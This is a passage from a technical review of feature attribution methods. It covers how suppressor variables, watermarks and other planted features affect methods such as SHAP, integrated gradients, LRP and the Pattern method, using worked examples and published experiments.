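Much of the later work starts from the examples in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart from many recording channels, then treat its weights as a map of where in the brain the states differ. Suppose one channel records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only that disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives both channels weights of the same size, although the second carries no information about the mental state.

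To compute exact scores, let the class s and the noise d be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The features are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and the model is f = x₁ − x₂, which always equals s.

If x₁ is 2 or −2, it determines the class. Half of the time x₁ is 0, and then both classes are equally likely, so x₁ alone carries 0.5 bits about the class. x₂ alone carries 0 bits, since the noise is independent of the class. Together they carry the full 1 bit, so x₂ has 0.5 bits of conditional class information given x₁.

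When s = 1 and d = −1, the input is (0, −1) and the output is 0 − (−1) = 1. The scores below use a zero baseline.

- Gradient times input: the gradients are 1 and −1, so x₁ scores 1 × 0 = 0 and x₂ scores −1 × −1 = 1.
- Integrated gradients: the gradients are the same everywhere between (0, 0) and (0, −1), so the scores are again 0 and 1.
- Ablation: x₁ is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing and it scores 0. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x₂ scores 1.
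- SHAP with independent replacement: missing features take values from the data, where both average 0. The average output is 0 when neither feature is known, 0 when only x₁ is known, 1 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are. x₁ adds 0 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ adds 1 either way.

All four methods attribute the whole output to the feature that carries no class information. The basic and z⁺ rules of LRP do the same, because the contributions to the output are 0 and 1.

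Conditional replacement lowers the suppressor's score, but not to zero. If only x₁ = 0 is known, s is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the average output is 0. If only x₂ = −1 is known, the average is also 0. Each feature therefore adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

The model has only four possible inputs, so the scores for the whole dataset fit in a small table.

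| s, d | Input | Output | First four methods: x₁, x₂ | Conditional Shapley: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, −1 | (0, −1) | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| −1, 1 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| −1, −1 | (−2, −1) | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Mean absolute score | | | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 |

The first four methods rank the two features equally when their scores are averaged in the usual way, which takes absolute values first. Averaging the signed scores within one class would separate the features. For s = 1, the average is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because the noise is the same in both classes and cancels out.

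### From weights to patterns

In a second example from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, the uninformative channel, x₂, gets twice the weight of the informative one, x₁. x₁ averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, x₂ averages 0 in both, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. In their sample, the class label had a correlation of 0.83 with x₁, 0.04 with x₂, and 0.92 with the best combination, x₁ + 2x₂. The large weight on x₂ is needed to cancel the noise in x₁. Conversely, a channel that contains the signal can get a small weight.

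Their remedy distinguishes two kinds of model. A backward model, such as a classifier, extracts the signal from the channels. A forward model describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel, and this is what a map of the brain should show. For a linear classifier with a single output, one can get the forward model, up to a common scale, by replacing each weight with the covariance between that feature and the classifier's output:

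aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f).

In the worked example, f equals s, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the second example, the weights 1 and 2 become a pattern proportional to 1 and 0. Later papers call this the Pattern method.

The score is exactly zero only when the classifier is the best possible one. If a penalty on large weights had left the model at f = x₁ − 0.8x₂, its output would be s + 0.2d, and the pattern would be 1.2 and 0.2. The score of 0.2 correctly reflects the correlation between this imperfect model's output and the noise, but the noise is still uncorrelated with the label.

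### What the common methods give a suppressor

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores for many methods. Their data have two equally common classes, labelled 1 and −1, and two features. The class shifts the mean of x₁ but does not affect x₂. Both features contain Gaussian noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The model is linear and is the best possible classifier for these data. Its weights are α for x₁ and −αk for x₂, where k = c·s₁/s₂ and α = 1/√(1 + k²), which gives the weight vector a length of 1.

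| Method | Score of the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −αk |
| LIME | proportional to −αk |
| SHAP, independent replacement | −αk·x₂ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline x₂′ | −αk·(x₂ − x₂′) |
| SHAP, conditional replacement | ½(αc²·h(x₁) − αk·x₂) |
| Rise in squared error when the weight of x₂ is set to 0 | α²c²s₁² |
| Rise in squared error when x₂ is shuffled | 2α²c²s₁² |
| Pattern | 0 |
| FIRM | 0 |

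LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input and uses its coefficients as scores. FIRM takes the average output for each value of a feature and measures how much that average varies. In the conditional SHAP formula, h(x₁) is the expected noise in x₁ given its value. (For integrated gradients, the paper prints a formula with squared terms that does not follow from the definition; the table gives what the definition implies for a linear model.)

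If the noise in the two features is correlated, the scores above the last two rows are generally nonzero, although a score for a single input can be zero by coincidence, for example when x₂ equals its baseline value. A counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision, also involves x₂. In the worked example, the point on the boundary nearest to (0, −1) is (−0.5, −0.5), so the two features change by the same amount.

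Pattern and FIRM give x₂ a score of zero because they relate the output to each feature separately, across the inputs in the data. The best classifier removes the noise that x₂ shares with x₁, so its output does not vary with x₂ across those inputs. Deep Taylor decomposition, a generalisation of LRP, also gives x₂ zero if its reference point is an estimate of the noise. Each score is then the feature's weight times its pattern, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in the worked example. With other reference points, the method can give almost any scores.

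Two rows of the table describe tests that researchers often use to judge attribution maps. Removing or shuffling x₂ makes the predictions worse, so a map that gives x₂ a high score does better on a removal test than one that gives it zero. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues conclude that these tests can't determine whether a high score for a suppressor is correct.

They also argue that looking only at the top features doesn't solve the problem, because the weight of the suppressor, x₂, can be about 0.9 when that of the informative feature, x₁, is about 0.4. This difference is partly due to units, since x₂ varies much less than x₁ in their example and so needs a larger weight to have the same effect. In this two-feature model, mean absolute SHAP scores with independent replacement always rank x₁ first, because the noise in x₁ alone contributes at least as much to the output as x₂ does, and the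 class signal adds to that.

That guarantee does not extend to more features. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 small artificial images each, with the 64 pixels of each image as features. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left, and a separate noise component appeared in the upper left and upper right. Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, LRP and permutation importance (the shuffling test) gave the upper right, which had no class information, much more importance than the lower left, which contained the class signal without this noise component.

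A map's score is the chance that a class-related pixel ranks above an unrelated one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and Pattern came close to 1. Two extensions of Pattern to neural networks also did well, but their maps for single images looked much like the average map and hardly resembled the images they were supposed to explain.

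### The association requirement

Wilming, Budding and colleagues propose that a feature may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Haufe and colleagues call this rule, the statistical association property, necessary but not sufficient for the main uses of attribution. Under this rule, x₁ in the worked example may have a non-zero score, but x₂ must have a score of zero.

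The requirement applies to each feature separately, which is a problem when features are informative only in combination. Read strictly, it would require a score of zero for both fair coins in the earlier example, even though together they determine the label.

A better definition of importance would have to distinguish suppressors from features that are informative only in combination, such as two fair coins whose product is the label. The data alone aren't always enough to do this. Suppose the label y and the noise b are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a faulty instrument records a = y·b. Here b is a suppressor, because it only flips the sign of the reading. But a and b are distributed exactly like two fair coins whose product is the label. Whether b is noise or half of a meaningful combination depends on how the data were generated, which Haufe and colleagues point out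 is true of a variable's role in general. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues say that complex, non-linear settings still need clear definitions of importance.

### A correction for non-linear models

The Pattern method applies to linear models and gives one set of scores for a whole dataset. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt it to single predictions of any network. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with LIME or a similar method, which approximates the network near the chosen input by a linear model with weights w. It then computes the output of this local model, ỹ = w·x, for the training examples, giving more weight to examples close to the chosen input. The score of a feature is its weighted covariance with that output, divided by the output's variance plus a constant λ that stabilises the estimate:

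aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ).

The scores are based on the local model's output instead of the true label because scores based on the label would explain the task, not the network.

A small demonstration of PatternLocal uses two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and noise d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. A network can recover the product s₁s₂ as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). At the input (2, 1, 0), the gradients of this product with respect to the three features are 1, 2 and 1, so the suppressor x₃ gets the same weight as x₁. If the signals and the noise all have variance 1, the features' covariances with the local output are 1, 2 and 0, so PatternLocal removes x₃.

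The proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but the method gives nearby examples more weight, which matters when the weighting is narrow. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around the input, the scores are in the ratio 7:11:2, and with a much narrower curve they return to 1:2:1. A more local explanation therefore removes less of the suppressor's score. In their simulation, however, Gjølbye and colleagues found scores close to zero for x₃.

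The demonstration also conflicts with the association requirement. Taken alone, x₁ and x₂ have no association with the label either, because s₁s₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the value of either signal alone. PatternLocal gives both features non-zero scores, and the researchers count this as correct.

They then tested the method on 40,000 artificial images in which the class determined the shape or sign of small block figures. Half of the set-ups had smooth background noise, so background pixels could help a network remove noise from the figures. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two figures, and when the figures could move and rotate over unsmoothed noise. With moving figures and smooth noise, it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than simple edge detectors, which do not use the network.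 As the researchers increased the share of smooth noise in the combination task, the other methods got worse while PatternLocal remained stable.

In the second test, a convolutional network classified artificial lesions in brain scans as regular or irregular in shape. One measure was how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. The other was the share of attribution that fell outside the lesions. Lower scores are better on both measures.

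| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

With all the scores included, PatternLocal did worse than integrated gradients and even the edge filter. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this result to the many regions with middling scores and regard the comparison limited to scores above 0.9 as more realistic. PatternLocal had the smallest distance in that comparison, but 83% of its attribution still fell outside the lesions. Integrated gradients averaged 54%, though this varied greatly between scans. The paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods is too strong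 for these results.

Tuning may also have favoured PatternLocal. For each method with adjustable settings, the researchers chose the values that gave the best match to the true masks on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had more settings to adjust than most of its rivals, several of which had none. In real use, there are no true masks to tune against. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples near the input, with corresponding parts in the same positions. Standardised medical scans may meet this condition, but ordinary photographs usually do not.

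### Whether a suppressor's high score is an error

One objection to the whole effort is that the high score is correct, because the model f = x₁ − x₂ needs x₂. In the worked example, a classifier can be right 100% of the time with both features, but at most 75% of the time without x₂. At the input (0, −1), x₁ leaves the two classes equally likely and x₂ determines which is correct. This is why x₂ has 0.5 bits of conditional class information. A method that gave x₂ a score of zero would misdescribe how the model reached its output, and an engineer who disconnected x₂ because of that score would lose a quarter of the correct predictions. On this view, the mistake is treating a score for the model as a measure of class information.

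Defenders of the requirement accept that x₂ influences the model. Wilming, Budding and colleagues distinguish the features that influence a model, here x₁ and x₂, from those associated with the label, here only x₁. They worry about what people will infer from the scores. In their example, a marker for a disease has a different normal level in men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a high score. A clinician may then conclude that sex is linked to the disease, while someone who knows that it isn't may reject a sound model for relying on sex.

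Haufe and colleagues apply the argument to protected attributes. A high score for sex in a hiring model does not necessarily show discrimination, because the model may be using sex to remove its influence from the other inputs. The worked example shows how this can happen. The output always equals s, so it is independent of x₂. If the noise changes, both features change and the output stays the same. Ablation changes x₂ without changing x₁, which breaks the relationship that makes the subtraction work. It correctly measures the effect of editing one number in the input, but this differs from the effect of a change in what that number records.

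The weight this reply deserves depends on how people read the scores. Wilming, Budding and colleagues believe people typically infer that an "important" feature is associated with the label, and they support this with examples instead of a study of readers. Their belief is plausible, since papers often present highlighted brain regions or genes as discoveries.

The two sides also partly have different users in mind. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know which inputs the model uses in order to delete the rest. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues had made a similar distinction years earlier. Someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs accurate decoding, so they should keep the heartbeat channel. But a high weight on that channel is misleading for a surgeon, who needs to know where the brain signal comes from before deciding where to cut.

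### Informative features that score zero

A feature can also carry information about the class and score zero because the model ignores it. Suppose the worked example has a third feature, x₃, that equals s three quarters of the time and −s otherwise. On its own, x₃ carries about 0.19 bits about the class, but x₁ − x₂ already predicts the class perfectly, so the model can give x₃ a weight of zero. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, ablation and SHAP with independent replacement then score x₃ zero on every input and rank it below the suppressor x₂, which carries no information about the class.

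The association requirement restricts only non-zero scores, so a method can meet it while giving some informative features a score of zero. Because a model may not have used every informative pixel, Wilming, Budding and colleagues included a measure of the precision of the highest scores, which hardly penalises a method for missing informative pixels.

Methods that use the correlations in the data give x₃ a nonzero score, even though changing it has no effect on the model's output. Pattern scores the three features 1, 0 and 0.5, where 0.5 is the covariance of x₃ with the output. Conditional Shapley values at the input (0, −1, 1) give the same score, one third, to x₁ (partly informative), x₂ (a suppressor) and x₃ (ignored by the model). The average output is 1 once x₁ and x₂ are both known, 0.5 if x₃ is known but one or both of the others are missing, and 0 otherwise. Each feature therefore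 adds one third when averaged over the orders in which the features can become known.

The choice of method affects which features an engineer would keep. A classifier that uses the two features Pattern ranks highest, x₁ and x₃, can be right at most 87.5% of the time, while one that uses x₁ and x₂ can be right every time.

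## Experiments that plant informative and uninformative features in the data

Nobody knows in advance which pixels of an ordinary photograph carry class information, so a heatmap cannot be checked against a known answer. Some researchers therefore plant a feature, such as a watermark, in the pictures and choose how often it appears in each class. If the two classes are equally common, a watermark on 80% of the pictures in one class and 20% in the other carries about 0.28 bits of class information, while a watermark on half of the pictures in each class carries none. The researchers then train a network on the altered pictures and measure how much of the attribution falls on the planted feature.

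Experimenters control which planted features are informative about the class, but not which ones the network learns to use. A network may ignore an informative watermark or depend on an uninformative one, for instance as a suppressor variable. The experiments differ mainly in how they account for these possibilities.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. They used three versions of the dataset, two of which included a watermark on some photographs. The watermark was a bright, translucent logo with some text, always in the same place near the top, and it covered 12% of the pixels. In the first version it appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in the second it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. The researchers trained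 25 networks on each version and tested them all on new pictures prepared in each of the three ways.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve, times 100. This is the percent chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so random guessing would give 50.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
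|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row used the watermark when it was informative, since their score fell by 13 points once the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks in the second row scored about the same on every test set, so they had learned to classify images with the watermark without using it as a sign of a dog.

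Clark and colleagues then took 1,440 test pictures, made a watermarked copy of each, and computed attribution maps for both versions. They measured the watermark's relative importance, which is the average absolute score of the pixels in its area divided by the average absolute score of all pixels. A value of 1 means that pixels in the area score the same on average as pixels in the whole picture. The watermark covers 12% of the pixels, so at a value of 2 it accounts for about 24% of the total absolute score.

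They used integrated gradients, two LRP rules, and two methods not yet described in this report, gradient SHAP and deconvolution. Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients at random points between the baseline and the input. Deconvolution runs a backward pass that keeps only positive signals. For comparison, they measured the raw pixel values and the output of a Laplace filter (an edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours), neither of which uses the network.

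The first three columns below give the mean relative importance of the watermark in the cat pictures that had one. The other two give the percentage of the variation in relative importance, over cats and dogs together, explained by whether the picture had a watermark and by whether watermarks had been informative or uninformative in training.

| Method | Trained: mostly on dogs | Trained: half of each | Trained: none | Explained by presence | Explained by informativeness |
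|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 54% | 3% |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 39% | 0% |
| Raw pixel values | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 51% | 0% |

The first column is higher than the second for every attribution method, but not by much. The gap would be large if the scores followed class information. The highest values come from networks that were not trained on watermarked images. For networks trained on uninformative watermarks, the edge filter gives about the same result as most of the methods.

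The watermark always appeared in the same place, so its absence was as informative about the class as its presence. Of the pictures without a watermark, 80% were cats. Scores that tracked class information should therefore have highlighted the empty spot as well, but in the networks that relied on the watermark, the relative importance of that spot was only 1.00 to 1.17.

Clark and colleagues consider three explanations for a high score besides the watermark being informative about the class: the network uses the watermark as a suppressor, the watermark is new to the network, or the watermark is conspicuous. They conclude that conspicuousness, which they call salience, is the main cause, but they do not fully dismiss information and novelty. Novelty has some support because training without watermarks raised every method's scores.

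The figure of 2 to 3% also understates the effect of informativeness, because the calculation pooled watermarked and unwatermarked pictures, and training made little difference to the scores in the unwatermarked half. The published means and standard errors imply that, among watermarked pictures alone, informativeness explained about 11% of the variation for integrated gradients and about 20% for the alpha-beta rule.

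The researchers name the alpha-beta rule as an exception. Adding the watermark to a cat picture raised its relative importance by 1.10 in the networks trained on informative watermarks and by 0.79 in those trained on uninformative ones. This difference is real, but a user with only one network and one set of heatmaps couldn't detect it without a second network for comparison.

### Reversed colour codes and changed lightness

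A watermark is both brighter than its surroundings and full of edges. To separate the effects of brightness and edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 brightest. The pictures looked the same and the networks were as accurate as before. But for Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, adding a watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area instead of raising it. The same was true of integrated gradients, except that there was no visible shift for networks trained without watermarks.

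This reversal is largely due to the zero baseline, since integrated gradients scale a pixel's score by its distance from the baseline. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the output rises in proportion to brightness, the pixel scores 0.9 with the usual code and a baseline of 0. Reversing the code makes the zero baseline white instead of black, so the pixel's value becomes 0.1 and its score is 0.1 in absolute terms, although the picture and the network's answer haven't changed.

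Deconvolution does not multiply by the pixel value, and it still gave the watermark more importance with the reversed code. The alpha-beta rule also gave the watermark more importance, but the paper is inconsistent about which networks showed this increase. The results section reports it for all three kinds of network, but the discussion leaves out the networks trained on uninformative watermarks.

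Brightness can't be the whole explanation even with the usual code. The watermark raised the relative value of its pixels to 1.40, but integrated gradients gave the watermark between 1.64 and 2.44, depending on the training and the class. The gradients must therefore have been larger at those pixels too, either because of the edges or because of what the networks had learned.

A second study changed the lightness of whole pictures. It used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, coded by hue, lightness and saturation. In one version of the dataset, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened a quarter. In the third, they kept the lightness at a common standard. Networks trained on the first version depended heavily on lightness. Their area under the ROC curve was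 96.8 on similar pictures but only 64.3 when lightness no longer indicated the class.

In the first version, dark and light pictures were equally informative, since one kind indicated animals and the other vehicles. If the scores reflected how informative a feature was, the lightness channel should have received more importance in both. Four of the five methods gave it more in light pictures and less in dark ones, whichever dataset the network had been trained on. Deconvolution was again the exception, because it gave lightness slightly more importance in both kinds of picture, and only when lightness had been informative in training. This is the desired behaviour, although deconvolution did no better than the other methods in the watermark study.

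### What the watermark scores leave open

All of these measurements use absolute scores, which are averaged over the colour channels and not specific to a class. An area can have large absolute scores but little effect. Suppose that ten pixels in the watermark score +1 for "dog" and ten score −1. The absolute scores sum to 20, but the area adds nothing to the dog logit. If all twenty pixels score +1, the area adds 20 to the logit, but the absolute sum is still 20 and the relative importance is unchanged. Networks that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs may have given it consistently positive scores for "dog", while the other networks gave it a mixture. Clark and colleagues did not report signed scores, so their results can't exclude this.

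Many heatmaps, however, show only absolute scores. A viewer would see the watermark highlighted in every case and could easily take it for a shortcut the network had learned.

The paper also goes beyond its evidence when it describes the scores as largely independent of the model. Supporting that conclusion would require measuring how much each network's output depended on the watermark. The accuracy table suggests that even networks trained without watermarks responded to them. Their area under the curve fell from 89.8 on clean pictures to 87.1 when half of the pictures in each class had a watermark, and to 84.7 when the watermarked pictures were mostly of dogs. The watermark apparently made these networks favour "cat", although the 84.7 figure varied considerably between networks. A faithful method should attribute some of that effect to the watermark.

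The experiment shows that, in these networks, a high score for the watermark was almost no evidence that the watermark carried class information. Clark and colleagues used one simple kind of network and each method's default settings. They did not control the information in the animals, which may have received even higher scores than the watermark in some pictures.

### A digit in one block and a pattern in the other

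In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. They ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.

On ordinary pictures they had no planted features to check against, so they built on a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues had proposed in 2019. Since a network can react unpredictably to pictures with missing pixels, ROAR trains a new network on pictures with the pixels already removed. Shah and colleagues added a comparison between the two ends of the ranking:

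DiffROAR(k) = accuracy after retraining on the top k% of pixels − accuracy after retraining on the bottom k%.

In each case they set all the other pixels to zero. A random ranking gives 0 on average, and a negative result means the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful for telling the classes apart.

For simple fully connected networks, the difference was positive on photographs of house numbers and about 0 on small pictures of clothing. For residual networks on two sets of object photographs, it was negative whenever k was below 40%. Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered slightly to increase its error as much as possible, made the difference positive on all four datasets. With k at 20%, the difference for three other architectures was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

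The choice of pixels may have helped the retrained networks, because the mask depended on the gradient of the predicted class and its shape could therefore carry information about the label, as with the label leakage described earlier. Shah and colleagues acknowledge another weakness: a retrained network may learn different features from the original one. They also ranked pixels by signed gradients, but their appendix is inconsistent about the outcome. They write in its introduction that signed gradients fail for both kinds of network, but the detailed results are clearly positive for adversarially trained ones.

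One experiment used pictures in which the informative part was known. Each picture had two blocks, one above the other. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class. The other held a square with lines across it, which was the same for both classes. The block on top was chosen at random. Networks classified 99.99% of new pictures correctly, and blanking the square left almost every prediction unchanged.

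The gradients highlighted both the square and the digit with ordinary training, but only the digit with adversarial training. Shah and colleagues suspected that ordinary networks respond in every place where a digit might be, and that the gradients show all these places in every picture, which they called feature leakage. They tested this on a second dataset where the digit was always on top, and the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit.

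Integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, ablation of small patches, and averaging gradients over noisy copies of the picture also marked both blocks when the digit's position varied. When the position was fixed, they marked only the digit, except that LRP also marked the square in a residual network.

### The proof of feature leakage

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can arise in a simplified problem. In its simplest case there are ten features. One of the first five, chosen at random for each input, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining nine are 0. Write s for the sum of the first five features. The proof shows that a very wide network with one hidden layer can arrive at a function proportional to

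f = max(0, 1 + s) − max(0, 1 − s),

which equals 2s as long as s lies between −1 and 1. This function classifies every input correctly. But it depends on the first five features only through their sum, so its gradient is equally large for all five, including the four that are 0 in the current input. The gradient is zero for the last five, which are never informative. It thus identifies the features that are informative somewhere in the dataset but not the one that is informative in this input.

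The theorem applies to infinitely wide networks whose training converges, and it shows only that such a solution exists among those with the widest margin between the classes. In practice, a network with 10,000 hidden units did give all five features equal weight.

For adversarial training Shah and colleagues have a conjecture instead of a proof. They expect the network to treat each feature separately, with a function proportional to the sum over the first five features of

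max(0, 3xᵢ − 1) − max(0, −3xᵢ − 1).

Each term stays at 0 until its own feature is larger than 1/3 or smaller than −1/3. A small change to one of the four empty features therefore has no effect, and only the informative feature has a nonzero gradient.

Multiplying by the input would also solve the simplified problem. The four empty features would score 0, as they would under ablation with a zero baseline, because they are already at the baseline. This multiplication would not solve the problem for the block pictures, because the square has non-zero pixels.

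It is debatable whether leakage is an error. The gradient describes how the logit would change if the pixels changed, and drawing part of a digit over the square could well change it. Shah and colleagues accept that the result seems natural in hindsight, but they object that readers would take a highlighted square to be a reason for the network's answer.

### Labels that depend only on the planted feature

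In the watermark study, a network could classify fairly well using the animals alone, so nobody could tell how much it should rely on the watermark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this uncertainty by changing the labels. They kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, then planted a feature according to the new label. When r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so nothing in the original picture helps predict them. Any network that does clearly better than chance must be using the planted feature.

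Their procedure also avoids a problem they identify in retraining tests such as ROAR. Suppose a network uses only one feature, but a second would serve equally well. After the first is removed, the retrained network switches to the second and is just as accurate, so the first wrongly appears unimportant. Their procedure uses random labels, so the network has no second feature to switch to.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of easily confused bird species. They altered a region of each picture in the positive class by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, adding noise, or adding a watermark. For the 70 networks that were more than 95% accurate, they computed the share of the absolute attribution that fell in the altered region, or in the corresponding region of an unaltered picture. They counted attribution to the empty spot as correct because a network can use the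 absence of a watermark as evidence for the other class.

The share of attribution inside the region should have been close to 100%, whatever the region's size. None of the five methods (plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came near that. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% a random map would have scored.

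The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though presence and absence determined the label equally well. SHAP also gave a larger share of the attribution to watermarks in larger type. Visibility had no consistent effect for the other methods and planted features. Favouring visible features is a practical problem because people most need help finding artefacts they would not notice themselves.

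Some results for SHAP do follow what the network learned. As a network became more accurate during training, SHAP gave a growing share to the watermark. The share fell when the researchers raised r, which made the original pictures more informative. They compared the share with a bound from the Shapley formula, applied to the accuracy of a perfect classifier. That accuracy is 0.5 with no features, 1 with the planted region alone, and at most r with the rest of the picture alone. The planted region therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 1 − r if it comes second. Averaging these and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives a share of at least 1.5 − r. With r = 0.8, the planted region should get at least 70%.

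SHAP's share for the watermark decreased with r as expected, and plain gradients also stayed near the permitted range, but only in pictures that carried the watermark. For the other planted features, even SHAP showed no such trend. However, the bound concerns accuracy over a dataset, while SHAP divides the output for a single picture, so a mismatch doesn't prove that SHAP divided the output wrongly.

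Requiring a share of nearly 100% is too strict for some of the planted features. A network can recognise a brightened patch more easily by comparing it with the surrounding pixels, which show how light the original picture was. Like the white card in the tomato photographs, those pixels help only in combination with another feature, but a faithful method should still give them a score. This objection is weaker for the watermark, on which SHAP did best, because a network can recognise the watermark by its shape.

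Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network with an attention mechanism, which assigns each word a weight before combining them, was over 97% accurate, but it put only 8.6% of the weight on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone, did much better. The researchers trained them to select a fixed share of the words, between 7% and 15%. All but one did about as well as that share allowed, selecting almost only articles when the share was small and almost every article when it was larger.

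In a harder version, the articles in one half of the review depended on the label, and the researchers chose those in the other half at random. The rationale models now selected at most about 9% of the words, almost all of them articles, but some models included uninformative articles and left out informative ones. The selected words looked equally convincing in both halves, so a reader could not have told which were informative.

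### Networks built by hand

Random labels force a network to use the planted feature, but the network may still use only part of it. In an example from *AttributionLab*, the planted objects appeared in the centre and at the edge of the picture, and a trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that ignored the centre would have described this network correctly, but would have been judged wrong if all the planted objects were assumed to matter.

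The researchers therefore set the weights of a network themselves. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, and its task is to name the most common of several colours on a plain background. Its first layers detect exact colours using only ReLUs. For a whole number x,

max(0, max(0, x − i) − max(0, x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two such steps gives a unit that responds only to a single number. A pixel matches a colour if its red, green and blue values all match, so the network adds the three responses, subtracts 2 and sets negative results to zero. The later layers count the matching pixels, and the count is the logit for that colour.

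In this network, every pixel of the target colour contributes equally to the answer. After the softmax, every pixel of a rival colour counts against it, and the background has no effect. The researchers compared each map with these true contributions. They measured the share of attribution that fell on relevant pixels (precision) and the share of the relevant area that the map covered (recall), then combined the two into an F₁ score. A method failed if its score was below 0.5. One failure shows that a method isn't faithful for all networks of this type, but a pass does little to show that it is.

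Deep SHAP passed only when the researchers ignored the signs of its scores. It found the coloured patches but gave pixels in the same patch both positive and negative scores, although they all had the same effect. LIME scores groups of pixels, and it passed or failed depending on the software that formed the groups. GradCAM passed for pixels that counted towards the answer because it covered most of them, but its blurred maps also extended beyond them.

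Integrated gradients and ablation passed only when the baseline was the true background, a dark grey with the value 20 in each colour channel. They failed with a black baseline, even though the two shades look almost the same. The pass is weaker evidence for the methods than it seems, because both assign 0 to any pixel that equals its baseline. By choosing the true background, the researchers had in effect specified which pixels to leave out, which nobody could do for a real photograph.

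The researchers also used the network to examine tests that add or remove pixels and observe the output. A hand-built network ignores unfamiliar colours, so they gave one version extra channels that react to such colours in arbitrary ways, as a trained network might. They then ranked the attribution methods against the true contributions and, separately, by three of these tests. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each test's ranking and the true ranking.

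| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts to them |
|---|---|---|
| Adding pixels (insertion) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Removing pixels (deletion) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
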